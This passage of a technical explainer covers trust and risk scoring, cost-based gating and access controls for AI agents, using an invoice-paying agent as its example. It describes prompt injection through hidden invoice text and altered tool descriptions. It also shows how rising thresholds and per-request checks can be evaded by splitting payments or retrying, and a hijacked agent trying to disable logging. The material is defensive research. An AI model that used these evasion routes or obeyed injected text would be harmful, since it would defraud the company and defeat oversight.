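CENTRY measures surprise as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the observed behaviour. If it had assigned a probability of 0.001 to a payment to a new account, the surprise would be 6.9, compared with 0.7 for an event with a probability of 0.5. Banerjee and Raju don't treat surprise as risk, since an unexpected action may be harmless and a harmful one may look routine. The audit is surprising but harmless, while the $4,200 payment that follows the white text may be barely surprising.

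Such a model can diagnose only the causes that its hidden states represent. A doctored invoice, for example, isn't a fault in the training data, the hardware or the model, although Banerjee and Raju allow for extra components such as external tools. They also accept that behaviour alone may not show which component is responsible.

One of Banerjee and Raju's mathematical guarantees is an upper bound on the average time CENTRY takes to detect a lasting rise in risk. The bound assumes that the calculation uses the correct new drift in the hidden state from the moment the change begins. In practice, most of the problem is finding out that something has changed. Banerjee and Raju state the assumption and call the conditions restrictive for arbitrary real-world changes.

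### How reliably does the agent behave?

Trust calls for a different model, because reliability is a rate and not a yes-or-no fact. Let $\theta$ be the probability that the agent handles an invoice correctly. The company doesn't know $\theta$, so it spreads its belief over all values from 0 to 1 using a *Beta distribution*, whose density is proportional to

$$\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$$

With $a=b=1$, every value is equally plausible. When the agent pays an invoice correctly, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by $\theta$, which is the same as adding 1 to $a$. A failure multiplies it by $1-\theta$, which adds 1 to $b$. The whole update is therefore a matter of counting, and the mean of the distribution is the trust score:

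$$T=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Jøsang and Ismail built a reputation system on this model in 2002, and several recent designs for AI agents adapt it.

The counts also show how much evidence lies behind a score. Starting from $a=b=1$, an agent with 9 correct payments out of 10 has a trust score of 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 900 correct out of 1,000, the score is 0.90 and the standard deviation is about 0.01. Anyone who receives only the score, without the counts, can't see this difference in uncertainty.

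Simple counting has two weaknesses for this purpose. It gives last year's payments as much weight as today's, and it lets one correct payment cancel out one wrong one. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, address both, in a design that keeps separate trust scores for several aspects of an agent's conduct. At each step they multiply the old counts by a *forgetting factor* $g$ between 0 and 1, and they count each failure as $w$ failures:

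$$a\leftarrow ga+1\ \text{ on success},\qquad b\leftarrow gb+w\ \text{ on failure}$$

The other count still shrinks by the factor $g$ at each step.

To see where the score settles, suppose the agent's true reliability stays at $r$. On average, $a$ gains $r$ per step and loses a fraction $1-g$ of its value. It stops changing when the gain equals the loss, at $a=r/(1-g)$. In the same way, $b$ settles at $w(1-r)/(1-g)$. Putting these into the formula for trust cancels the $1-g$:

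$$T^{*}=\frac{r}{r+w(1-r)}$$

If each failure counts three times as much as a success, an agent that is right 90 percent of the time ends up with a trust score of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. Expressed as odds, the score is the agent's true odds of success divided by the failure weight $w$, so with $w = 3$, nine to one becomes three to one.

| True reliability | Trust if $w=1$ | Trust if $w=3$ | Trust if $w=10$ |
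|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.99 |

Nipu and colleagues prove the formula for the average values of $a$ and $b$, but the average of the ratio between them can differ slightly from the ratio of their averages. In their simulation, with $g$ = 0.985 and $w$ = 3, the scores came within 0.007 of the formula on average. This confirms the algebra, but the simulation drew successes and failures at random from fixed rates, so it can't show whether real agents behave that way.

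### How fast trust falls and returns

The forgetting factor controls how quickly trust settles but doesn't affect the value it settles at. With $g$ = 0.95, $w$ = 3 and an agent that is right 99 percent of the time, the counts settle at $a$ = 19.8 and $b$ = 0.6, which gives a trust score of 0.97.

If the agent then starts to fail every time, its trust falls to 0.84, 0.74, 0.65, 0.58, 0.52 and then 0.47, dropping below 0.5 on the sixth failure. Without forgetting, an agent with 1,000 past successes would have to fail 334 times to fall below 0.5, even with each failure counted three times.

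Recovery is slower, but how much slower depends on the target score. After the sixth failure, the agent needs 54 straight successes to get back above 0.95, but only two to get back above 0.5. A company that suspends the agent below 0.5 and restores it at the same level would be restoring it after very little good behaviour.

At 60 invoices a day, the agent can achieve 54 successes and regain a score of 0.95 within one working day. By the end of that day, the previous day's evidence has less than 5 percent of its original weight. Raising $g$ to 0.995 makes the memory ten times longer. One failure then lowers a good agent's score only from 0.97 to 0.96, but it takes 56 straight failures to bring the score below 0.5.

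These figures count only detected failures. If the agent pays the stationery firm's invoice into a stranger's account, the system may count the payment as a success until the firm asks for its money weeks later. Missed failures also raise the level at which trust settles. With $w$ = 3, trust in an agent that is right 90 percent of the time should settle at 0.75, but if checks catch only half of its mistakes, it settles at 0.86.

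### Other ways to weigh the past

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a Beta score to decide when an agent qualifies for access to more sensitive data. It gives every user, agent, tool and piece of information a numbered level, with 0 the most sensitive. The score starts from $a=b=1$ and covers the agent's last 100 operations. Operations on more sensitive data carry more weight, given by $c\,e^{-k\cdot\text{level}}$, where $c$ and $k$ are constants set by whoever runs the system. If the score exceeds a threshold such as 0.98, a *verifier*, which is a reasoning model with a higher trust level than anything it judges, can move the agent up one level.

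The weights affect whether an agent can earn promotion. If every operation has a weight of 1, an agent can pass 0.98 after 49 clean operations. If instead $c$ = 1 and $k$ = 0.7, each step towards less sensitive data roughly halves the weight. An agent that handles only level-2 data then reaches at most 0.96 over 100 operations, so it can't earn promotion from that window. This limit is sensible, because good conduct with harmless data is only weak evidence of good conduct with bank details.

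When the verifier finds a violation, it immediately moves the agent to one level below the data it mishandled, whatever the agent's score. However, the score may still be high enough for the agent to qualify for promotion straight afterward. With equal weights, for example, 99 clean operations followed by one violation give a score of 100/102, or 0.9804, which is above the 0.98 promotion threshold.

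For a larger promotion, Li and colleagues require a longer history, such as 200 operations. The longer history guards against a lucky run but allows a slightly higher failure rate. With equal weights, an agent can pass with three violations in 200 operations, but not with two in 100.

When an agent has been idle, Johnson's design multiplies both $a$ and $b$ by $e^{-\delta t}$, where $t$ is the time since the agent was last active and $\delta$ sets the speed of the decay. Since both counts shrink in proportion, the trust score stays the same but becomes more uncertain.

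Suppose an agent has $a$ = 99 and $b$ = 1, for a trust score of 0.99. Johnson's simulation uses a decay rate of 0.01 per round, which leaves 5 percent of the evidence after 300 idle rounds. The score is still 0.99, but its standard deviation has grown from 0.01 to 0.04. If the agent now fails once, its score drops to 0.82. Without the decay, the same failure would have lowered it only to 0.98.

This seems right for an agent that comes back after a long break, when someone may have changed its model or tools. But a decision based on the score alone won't reflect the extra uncertainty. Johnson expects the decay to make agents lose influence unless they keep participating, but the formula for voting weight uses the mean, which the decay doesn't change. So an idle agent would keep its full voting weight until its next mistake. An accounts-payable system could avoid this by using a cautious estimate,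 such as the mean minus two standard deviations. In the example, that estimate falls from 0.97 to 0.91 during the break.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a memory store that several AI agents share on one person's computer. To stop an agent from filling it with false information, the system gives each agent a trust score and blocks it from writing or deleting when the score falls below 0.3. Bhardwaj calls the method Bayesian, but the published update rule is

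$$t_{i+1}=t_i+\frac{\delta}{1+0.01\,n}$$

Here $t$ is trust, which starts at 1, $n$ is the number of signals so far, and $\delta$ is a fixed amount for each type of signal. A consistent record of writes adds 0.01, and a write that contradicts earlier memories subtracts 0.02.

This rule doesn't apply Bayes' theorem. It has no prior distribution, and it doesn't use the probability that an honest or malicious agent would make a contradictory write. Adding points to log-odds can be exact, as in the earlier example, but this rule adds them directly to the score. The order of events also affects the result, because the first signal an agent receives counts in full and the 101st counts half as much. A mistake therefore lowers the score less the later it comes. A new agent falls below 0.3 after about 42 contradictory writes. If the system caps trust at 1, an agent with 1,000 earlier signals and a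 full score falls below 0.3 after about 460.

The evaluation uses a different method, in which each agent's trust is the mean of a Beta distribution that starts with $a$ = 2 and $b$ = 1. In one test, an agent that wrote false memories throughout its 200 operations ended at 0.048, while honest agents averaged 0.946. An agent that behaved well for 100 operations and then turned malicious ended at 0.249. Simple Beta counting with one observation per operation would have given 0.50, so the tested version must have counted bad behaviour more heavily or more often than good.

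The published rule would probably have blocked that agent too, because it gives a score of about 0.19 if we assume one signal per operation and a cap at 1. It may be a useful rule of thumb, but Bhardwaj's results are evidence only for the Beta version.

### What "Bayesian" guarantees

If the prior and likelihoods are right and the model describes how the signals relate to each other, Bayes' rule gives the correct probability for the available evidence. When the hidden state is fixed, the order in which the evidence arrives doesn't change the result. These are advantages over hand-picked points. An auditor who disagrees with a risk score of 50 percent can ask which of the prior, the ratio of 20, the ratio of 50 or the independence assumption is wrong.

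Applying Bayes' rule doesn't make those four inputs accurate, and a company could invent all of them and still call its system Bayesian. The scores can be tested only against outcomes, by checking whether a fifth of the agents scored at 20 percent turn out to be compromised.

The Beta model also assumes independence, because it treats each task as a separate trial with the same chance of success. If the payment service stops responding for ten minutes and the agent pays six invoices twice, the model counts six failures and lowers trust from 0.97 to 0.47. All six failures have the same cause, which may be a single fault in how the agent handles timeouts. That fault deserves attention, but the six failures are not six independent pieces of evidence about the agent's other work.

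Forgetting and penalties move the model further from Bayes' rule. With $g$ = 1 and $w$ = 1, the Beta update is exact for an agent whose reliability never changes. A forgetting factor is a convenient substitute for a proper model of how reliability drifts, like the model that carries the risk of compromise from day to day. It often works well enough, but choosing $g$ means deciding how quickly the score should react.

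The penalty is a bigger departure, because it counts each failure as three. Setting $w$ = 3 reflects the view that a bad payment costs more than a good one earns, but the resulting score looks like an estimate of reliability. Someone who reads a trust score of 0.75 as a 25 percent chance of failure would expect to lose $1,050 on a $4,200 payment, if a failure means losing the whole amount. The agent actually fails 10 percent of the time, so the expected loss is $420. If the next step weighs the score against the money at stake, it will count the cost of failure twice. A company can avoid this by keeping $w$ at 1 in the estimate and including the cost when it decides whether to allow the payment.

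## Turning the score into a decision about an action

To decide whether an agent may pay an invoice, a company needs to combine the risk score (say, 2 percent) with estimates of how much it could lose, what blocking a genuine payment would cost, and what it would cost to have someone check. It can then choose the option with the lowest expected cost.

### Allow, check or refuse

Suppose the company raises the accounts-payable agent's limit so that it can buy machinery, and the agent requests a payment of $50,000. The policy decision point can allow the payment, refuse it, or demand a step-up, which here means that a clerk phones the supplier. Let $p$ be the probability that the request is the work of a compromised agent, $L$ the loss if a bad payment goes through, and $C$ the cost of refusing a genuine one. (In Bayes' rule $C$ meant compromise. Here it is a sum of money.) The step-up costs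 $k$ every time and catches a share $d$ of compromised requests. The expected costs are:

$$\text{allow}=pL,\qquad \text{refuse}=(1-p)C,\qquad \text{step up}=k+p(1-d)L$$

Without a step-up, the company loses money only if it allows a request from a compromised agent or refuses one from an agent that isn't compromised. A step-up always costs $k$, plus $L$ for any bad request that the clerk fails to catch.

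Allowing and stepping up cost the same when $pdL=k$. Stepping up and refusing cost the same when $k+p(1-d)L=(1-p)C$. Solving both equations for $p$ gives the range in which a step-up is cheapest:

$$\frac{k}{dL}<p<\frac{C-k}{C+(1-d)L}$$

Suppose refusing a genuine payment costs $500 in late fees, and the phone call costs $2 of the clerk's time and catches 80 percent of bad requests. The lower limit is then 2/(0.8 × 50,000), or 0.005 percent, and the upper limit is 498/10,500, or about 4.7 percent.

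| Risk | Allow | Phone the supplier | Refuse | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $0.50 | $2.10 | $500 | Allow |
| 0.1% | $50 | $12 | $500 | Phone |
| 2% | $1,000 | $202 | $490 | Phone |
| 6% | $3,000 | $602 | $470 | Refuse |
| 50% | $25,000 | $5,002 | $250 | Refuse |

Before the company had any evidence about the agent, it estimated the risk at 0.1 percent, already twenty times the lower limit. It should therefore phone about every payment of this size, even when the agent has done nothing unusual. The score affects the decision only when the risk is high enough that a phone call no longer gives enough protection.

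Errors in the score matter most there. In the audit example, treating two related signals as independent gave a risk of 50 percent instead of the correct 2.4 percent. The company refuses the payment at 50 percent but phones the supplier at 2.4 percent, so the error would block a genuine payment.

The quantity $pL$ is Cheng and colleagues' quantified risk. They let the organisation choose the soft boundary, but here the price and quality of the check determine it. The boundary is $k/d$, or $2.50 of expected loss, for a payment of any size.

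The formula leaves out some costs, such as the cost of holding up a genuine payment when the clerk can't reach the supplier. If this happens with 2 percent of genuine payments, each check costs another $10 on average, and the lower limit rises sixfold to 0.03 percent. The upper limit depends heavily on $d$, which varies with the kind of proof the company asks for. If the call catches only 40 percent of bad requests, refusing becomes cheapest above 1.6 percent.

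$p$ can also differ from the agent's risk score, because a thief who controls the agent may let it go on paying real invoices as cover. If one in ten of its payments would then go to the thief, a risk score of 2 percent gives a $p$ of only 0.2 percent for each payment. The details of a request can raise $p$, since a payment to an unknown account is far more suspicious than a routine one.

### The same agent, a different threshold

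The agent also looks up suppliers' addresses in a public business directory. Suppose a lookup by a compromised agent could do $10 of damage by revealing whom the company deals with, and refusing a genuine lookup costs $1. A check still costs $2.

A step-up is now never the cheapest option, because refusing costs at most $1. The company only has to choose between allowing and refusing, which cost the same when $10p=1-p$, at a risk of 9.1 percent. More generally, a step-up is worth using at some level of risk only if

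$$k<\frac{dLC}{L+C}$$

The check can cost up to $396 for the $50,000 payment but must cost less than 73 cents for the lookup, which is too little to pay a person to do it.

If an agent's risk is 6 percent, the gateway should refuse the payment but still let the agent use the directory, because each action has its own threshold. If the company set a single threshold of 5 percent for every action, an agent at 4 percent could make the $50,000 payment unchecked, with an expected loss of $2,000, and an agent at 6 percent would lose access to a public directory.

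A company can sort actions into a few classes, such as public lookups, reading bank details, small payments and large ones, and give each class its own limits rather than price every possible tool call separately. The prices can be rough. If the company overestimates $L$ by a factor of two, the lower limit is half its correct value, and clerks make some unnecessary phone calls.

### Responses short of refusal

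A phone call is one of several ways to reduce the risk without stopping the agent. Each has its own price $k$, its own effectiveness $d$, and a cost $c$ of disrupting a healthy agent's work, so the company can compare them with one formula:

$$k+p(1-d)L+(1-p)c$$

Extra logging is the mildest response. The gateway might keep the full arguments and results of every tool call instead of a summary. This prevents nothing by itself, so it is useful only if the records help the company recover money or make the next score more accurate.

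Narrowing the token's scope reduces the possible loss and lets most of the agent's work continue. The company could cut the payment limit to $500, or let the agent read the supplier register but not edit it.

Shortening a token's lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy. A one-hour token stolen at a random moment has 30 minutes left on average, compared with two and a half minutes for a five-minute token. Either is long enough to make one large payment. A shorter lifetime also does little against prompt injection, because the hijacked agent can request another token. However, each request lets the identity server apply a newer risk score.

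Requiring a person's approval doesn't change the agent's permissions and delays only the actions that need approval. Suspending the agent stops all its work, including harmless work, so suspension usually has the highest cost $c$.

Suppose the agent's risk score reaches 2 percent one night with the invoice queue half finished. A compromised agent could steal $40,000 before morning. Suspending a healthy one would cost $2,000 in late payments and overtime. A $500 limit would reduce the possible theft to $4,000 and, if the agent is healthy, would cost $150 by delaying a few large invoices. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $800, suspension $1,960, and the limit $227. The limit is the cheapest option for risks between about 0.4 and 32 percent.

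These responses can be roughly ordered by severity, but the best one depends on the suspected attack as well as the score. For example, shortening a token's lifetime may help if the token has leaked, but not if the agent is acting on a doctored invoice. A company also needs a rule for lifting restrictions, because otherwise an agent whose score hovers near a threshold could be repeatedly restricted and released.

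### Microsoft's announcement of October 2026

On 19 October 2026 Microsoft announced a commercial version of such a ladder. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026), by the company's vice president for identity and network access, presents the features as a way to contain agent risk and adapt protection continuously. *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the controls as granting access per task and tightening it as an agent's risk rises.

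According to Clubic, a feature called Dynamic Permissions would start an agent with no standing permissions, give it only the access its task requires, and never give it more access than its user has. A second feature, Dynamic Agent Risk, then updates the agent's risk assessment as it works, and a third, Dynamic Conditional Access, applies restrictions when that risk changes.

Help Net Security reports that the system can block an agent from writing while still letting it read, narrow the data it can reach, restrict its network connections, shorten or revoke its access, or require a person's verified approval. At the highest risk levels, the system can isolate the agent's software or stop it. In Microsoft's example, a hijacked expenses agent loses its permission to approve expenses but can still review them. *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside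 enterprises*, in The Indian Express, reports Microsoft's claim that a company can contain a risky agent without locking out the employee who uses it.

The expenses example fits the reasoning for separate thresholds, because approving a claim can lose money and reviewing one mostly can't. But Dynamic Agent Risk, as Help Net Security describes it, also counts the resources an agent can reach and its potential impact, so a healthy agent with wide access might get a high score. If a policy then sets stricter thresholds for high-impact actions, it counts impact twice.

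All of this describes what the features are supposed to do. The Help Net Security account gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or figure for how soon a restriction takes effect. Speed especially needs measuring, because Microsoft's existing offline detections can lag well behind events. Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026) reports that Project Perception, the security system these features extend, became generally available in November, and describes it as simulating attacks, detecting threats and carrying out repairs under human supervision. This is evidence that the product launched, but it doesn't show whether customers are using the new access controls.

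### Actions the score should never decide

Suppose the agent asks to switch off the gateway's logging. If it succeeds, nobody may notice a theft for months, so the company puts the loss at $5 million. The lower limit for a step-up becomes 0.00005 percent, or one in two million, and no risk score is that accurate.

A faulty score could even let the request through. The model that left out the chance of a new attack gave a risk of about 4 in 10 billion after 30 quiet days. At that risk, allowing the agent to disable the logs has an expected cost of a fifth of a cent, far less than a phone call costs.

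A fixed prohibition avoids the problem and is consistent with the cost rule. The accounts-payable agent never has a good reason to switch off logging, edit its own permissions or delete payment records, so refusing these actions costs the company nothing. With $C$ at zero, refusal is the lowest-cost choice at any level of risk, and a score can't improve on it.

This doesn't apply to every action that looks dangerous. A ban on paying unregistered accounts also blocks payments to a genuine supplier that has changed banks, so $C$ is well above zero and a phone call is the better response.

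The gateway should check the prohibitions before the score, so that a record of good behaviour can't override them. It must also prevent the agent from changing them. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'* quotes Abdo's view that the controls on a model's access and actions must sit outside the model, where it can't tamper with them. An instruction in the agent's prompt never to touch the logs doesn't meet this requirement, because the agent might follow conflicting text in an invoice instead.

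### A budget for the whole task

The cost rule evaluates each request separately, which a thief can exploit. At a risk of 0.1 percent, allowing a $1,000 payment has an expected cost of $1, less than the cost of a phone call to check it. Someone who splits $50,000 into fifty such payments gets them all through unchecked, although the company would have checked a single $50,000 payment.

RATION, Du and colleagues' system, instead limits what an agent accumulates over a task. It keeps separate counts and compares each with its own limit, without estimating the probability of compromise or assigning a value to harm.

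Before a task starts, a language model called the Provisioner extracts any explicit limits from the user's request. A limit can restrict an argument to named values, cap a single action (for example, $200 per transfer), or cap a total over the whole task.

The Provisioner also assigns the request to a category of similar tasks. RATION uses past attack-free runs in that category to list the tools the agent used and to set thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact a third party, and the number of *tokens* (the units of text the model reads and writes, not access tokens). Each threshold defaults to the 95th percentile of the past values. For example, if 200 past runs are sorted in ascending order by the number of calls that changed data or contacted a third party, and the 190th run made four, the threshold is four.

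The thresholds are set so that up to 5 percent of those ordinary runs exceed each one, and up to 15 percent could exceed at least one of the three. Hard limits set this way would interrupt a lot of legitimate work, so RATION treats the two sources of rules differently.

A program called the Risk Monitor, which uses no language model, checks every tool call before it runs. If the call breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool that isn't on the list, the monitor blocks it and sends the agent the rule it broke. If the call would push a count over a historical threshold, the monitor only holds it and prompts the agent to reread the user's original request, then propose the call again if it is necessary or drop it if it isn't. After each hold, the threshold rises to 1.5 times its previous value so the same check doesn't interrupt the agent at every later step.

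Some of the defaults are permissive. A request that fits no category gets access to every tool and the highest thresholds of any category. If the Provisioner twice produces explicit limits in an invalid format, the task runs without them, though a company handling payments might prefer to block it.

RATION would also miss the doctored invoice in the most natural case, where a clerk asks the agent to pay the stationery firm's invoice without giving an account number. The Provisioner doesn't restrict values that the agent discovers as it works, so the agent can use the fraudster's account number, which it reads from the white text. The agent makes the usual number of calls, so no limit stops the payment. A score that reacts to unknown accounts could catch this payment, while RATION is better suited to catching the fifty small ones if they belong to one task.

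### How well RATION did

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sets of agent tasks with planted injections. The hardest set, DTap, covers 14 fields of work and uses attacks written by an automated attacker. They compared RATION with 13 other defences, including repeating the user's request after each tool result, scanning text for injections, rerunning the agent without the user's request to see whether it makes the same call, and restricting the agent's tools. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of attacked runs in which the agent still finished the user's task.

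| Benchmark | Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, RATION | Task finished, undefended | Task finished, RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | GPT-5.4 | 38.7% | 16.5% | 65.7% | 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 1.4% | 55.1% | 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 62.5% | 0.0% | 58.2% | 76.9% |
| ASB | GPT-4.1 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 59.0% |

No other defence had both a lower attack rate and a higher completion rate than RATION on any of the four. On DTap, a filter that removes tools let through only 11.2 percent of attacks, but the agent finished just 27.3 percent of its tasks. Without attacks, RATION reduced task completion only slightly, from 80.7 to 80.4 percent on DTap and from 68.3 to 63.3 percent on AgentDyn, where the margin of error is about 12 points.

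Du and colleagues got the near-perfect results on AgentDyn and AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, an older model, because too few attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 to test a defence. Without any defence, GPT-5.4 resisted every attack on AgentDyn and all but 0.2 percent of those on AgentDojo. The improvement on DTap is smaller but is better evidence of how the defence works with stronger models. It also varies by field, with attack success falling from 32.8 to 10.3 percent in finance but only from 48.5 to 39.4 percent in medicine.

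Fixed rules also provided most of the protection on DTap's telecom tasks. Explicit limits reduced attack success from 42.3 to 14.7 percent, and the list of permitted tools reduced it to 6.4 percent. Adding the historical thresholds did not change it. The thresholds did more on AgentDyn, where they cut attack success from 5.9 to 1.4 percent, though task completion under attack also fell, from 63.6 to 57.3 percent.

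The approach can also help with ordinary errors. In the test with a missing web page, agents under the best rival defence behaved unsafely in 25 percent of runs, while agents under RATION never did. The test had only 12 tasks, so the difference is three runs.

RATION used between 6 and 53 percent more tokens than an undefended agent, depending on the benchmark. It makes two extra language model calls before each task, but none for monitoring.

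Du and colleagues state several limits of RATION. It can check only what the tools expose, so it has little to check when a tool accepts free-form commands. It doesn't check whether the agent's final answer is correct. Its thresholds need a representative history, and synthetic requests are an imperfect substitute. Completion without attacks on ASB dropped from 80.0 to 48.3 percent when they built the thresholds from synthetic requests.

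The design also assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. Attackers who knew the defence and had up to 200 tries per task raised the attack success rate on the telecom tasks from 6.4 percent to as much as 15.7 percent. All of these successful attacks used altered tool descriptions. In one case, a false billing rule led the agent to report a $75.89 bill as $80. Restoring the original descriptions before each task reduced the attack success rate to 1.2 percent, even after the attackers adapted again.

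### Does the rising threshold weaken it?

A threshold that rises whenever the agent reaches it doesn't limit the total number of calls. With a starting threshold of four data-changing calls, the monitor holds the fifth call and raises the threshold to 6, then holds the seventh and raises it to 9. After that it holds the 10th, 14th and 21st. An agent that retries every held call can make 30 payments with five interruptions and 300 with eleven. The number of interruptions grows only with the logarithm of the number of calls.

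The protection therefore depends on whether the reminder brings the agent back to its task. The agent that reconsiders has already read the injected text, which may still be in its context, and nobody else checks its answer.

The reminders seem to have worked on AgentDyn, since adding the thresholds removed about three quarters of the remaining successful attacks. Moving the threshold between the 80th percentile, the 95th and the highest past value changed attack success by at most 0.4 points on both AgentDyn and the telecom tasks. The sensitivity tests also varied the task categories and the Provisioner's model, but not the factor of 1.5. They don't show how RATION would do against an agent that keeps insisting.

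For payments, a company could let the threshold rise only three times, from 4 to 6, then 9, then 13.5. The agent would then need a person's approval for the fourteenth call. Du and colleagues expect systems with a user present to ask that user when an action breaks the policy. Explicit limits are even safer because they never rise.

Each count also covers only one task. If the agent handles each invoice as a separate task, thirty bad payments in a night can leave every count at its usual level. To stop them, the company would also have to keep a daily total for each agent.

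### When the judge is unsure

Both the cost rule and RATION require someone to have assigned the action a cost or recorded similar tasks in advance. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) addresses tasks for which no policy exists. In this design from Cisco, an agent submits its goal, and a language model acting as judge writes a temporary policy that lists the tools and operations the goal requires.

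Each tool has a risk score based on its importance to the business. The judge combines the scores of the tools in the policy, for example by taking the highest. It also estimates its uncertainty about the policy on a scale from 0 to 1. The system issues a token automatically only if neither number exceeds its threshold. Otherwise, a human security officer reviews the request.

In one of two worked cases, an agent wants to isolate a compromised database and restore a replacement. Changing the firewall has a risk of 9.5 out of 10 and restoring the backup has a risk of 7.0, so the task gets the higher score, 9.5. The judge's uncertainty is 0.75. Both values exceed their thresholds, 8.0 for risk and 0.6 for uncertainty, so the request goes to a person, who approves it for ten minutes. In the other case, an agent wants to count new sales leads and post the total to a chat channel. The risk is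 3.0 and the uncertainty is 0.10, so the agent gets its token immediately.

Fleming and colleagues report no experiments, and the cases illustrate the rule without testing it. Taking the highest score also misses the added risk from combining actions. An agent that reads the customer database and posts to a chat channel can leak the database, yet its combined score is no higher than the score for reading alone.

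Separate thresholds for risk and uncertainty can also send the wrong request to a person. A task with a risk of 7.9 and an uncertainty of 0.59 is approved automatically, while one with a risk of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.61 goes to a person. If risk is the size of the harm and uncertainty is the chance that the policy is wrong, the approved task has more than seven times the expected harm of the other. The cost rule avoids this by multiplying risk by uncertainty.

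Uncertainty about $p$ may still be worth treating separately, because it affects whether to investigate before deciding. The expected costs depend only on the average value of $p$, so a judge who is sure the risk is 5 percent and one who thinks it is equally likely to be 0 or 10 percent should make the same immediate decision. For the $50,000 payment, both refuse, at an expected cost of $475. But finding out which value is correct would let the unsure judge allow the payment half the time, at no cost, and refuse it the other half, at an expected cost of $450. The average cost would fall to $225, so finding out is worth up to $250.

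This works only if the estimate of the judge's uncertainty is accurate. Fleming and colleagues suggest basing it on how much the judge's answers vary over repeated runs, or how much several models disagree. A model that makes the same mistake on every run would look certain. Fleming and colleagues leave calibration to future work, along with defences against injections that target the judge's risk and uncertainty figures.

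One proposal for saving time is to store automatic approvals and reuse them for identical requests. For an accounts-payable agent, that would undo much of the benefit of scoring. If someone hijacked the agent on Tuesday, an approval stored on Monday would still get it a token for the same task. The company would therefore have to discard stored approvals whenever the agent's risk score rises.

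## What stronger proof an agent can be asked for

When someone signs in from abroad, a bank may ask for an extra code that it sends to the customer's phone, which a thief who bought her leaked password doesn't have. This works only while the password and the code stay independent. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) explain in *Approve What, Exactly?* that a customer who types both into the same fake web page gives the thief both, so the code adds no protection.

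A company would like a similar test for an agent whose risk score has risen. But an agent has no phone, its token and key often sit on the same machine, and at night there may be no person to ask.

### The step-up exchange for people

Much web software uses the OAuth family of standards to issue access tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (RFC 9470; Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) defines how a service can ask for stronger or more recent proof, for example when a clerk uses an ordinary web application to pay $50,000.

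1. The application sends the payment request with its access token.
2. The payment service refuses. Its reply contains the error code `insufficient_user_authentication` and states the requirement. A field called `acr_values` lists the acceptable kinds of sign-in, and `max_age` gives the longest allowed time, in seconds, since the clerk last responded to a sign-in prompt.
3. The application sends the clerk's browser to the identity server with the same requirement, and she signs in with, say, a security key.
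4. The identity server issues a new token that records how and when she signed in.
5. The application repeats the request with the new token. The service checks the record and makes the payment.

Renewing a token doesn't change the recorded sign-in time, so the application can't make an old sign-in look recent. If the clerk can't meet the requirement, the identity server should return an error instead of a weaker token, because the service would reject the weaker token and the application would have to request another. The standard lets each service decide when to demand a step-up, so a risk score could trigger one.

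But the exchange depends on a user who can respond to a prompt. An agent clearing invoices at 2 a.m. has no such user, and if the agent could answer the prompt with its own key, a hijacked agent could too. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that agents often act long after a person's last session, so an approval step can't rely on an open browser. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes one remedy, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, a standard that lets an agent request a person's authorization through a separate channel while its task waits. This makes the person easier to reach but still requires someone to answer.

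In Microsoft's Conditional Access, the proof an agent can be asked for depends on whose identity it uses. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* allowed a policy to require multi-factor authentication when an agent acted for a signed-in user. If the agent acted under its own identity, or had its own user account and mailbox like a member of staff, a policy could only block it. Microsoft provided a template that blocks agent identities at high risk, and instructed customers to block agents' user accounts at medium or high risk. In September, its documentation for Microsoft Azure in China still described a policy that blocks every agent except approved ones. The features Microsoft announced in October include a person's verified approval, which would partly address the lack of alternatives to blocking.

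A system that can block an action but can't demand a check can be expensive. For the $50,000 payment at a risk of 2 percent, the expected cost is $490 for refusing it and $202 for checking it with a phone call.

Even when a second factor is available, it may check the user rather than the agent. If the clerk asks the agent to pay the stationery firm, her code proves that she is at the keyboard, but the agent can still follow the white text on the invoice and send the money to a stranger. The conditions Microsoft lists for this case also concern the user, including the network she signs in from rather than the one where the agent runs. An agent that uses an API key, a fixed password for software, bypasses these policies.

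### Six kinds of proof

An ordinary access token is a *bearer* token, which works for anyone who holds it. A company can instead tie the token to a key, so that the agent must prove with each connection or request that it holds the matching private key. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both ends prove their identity this way. A thief who copied only the token from a log file can't use it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping the private key in hardware so that nobody can copy it. But a hijacked agent can still get signatures from the hardware without copying the key.

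*Attestation* is signed evidence about which software is running and where. The verifier sends a random number, which the machine includes in its signed answer to show that the answer is new. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a key proves possession but doesn't prove who is operating the agent or whether someone has changed its code. In its design, a cryptographic fingerprint of the program serves as the program's identity, and the agent supplies a proof that it is running that program. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's skills. The agent's certificate contains a fingerprint of its approved skills, and the verifier denies access if its current skills don't match. This check would detect that someone had secretly given the accounts-payable agent a tool for changing bank details, but it would also stop the agent after a legitimate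 update until somebody issued a new certificate.

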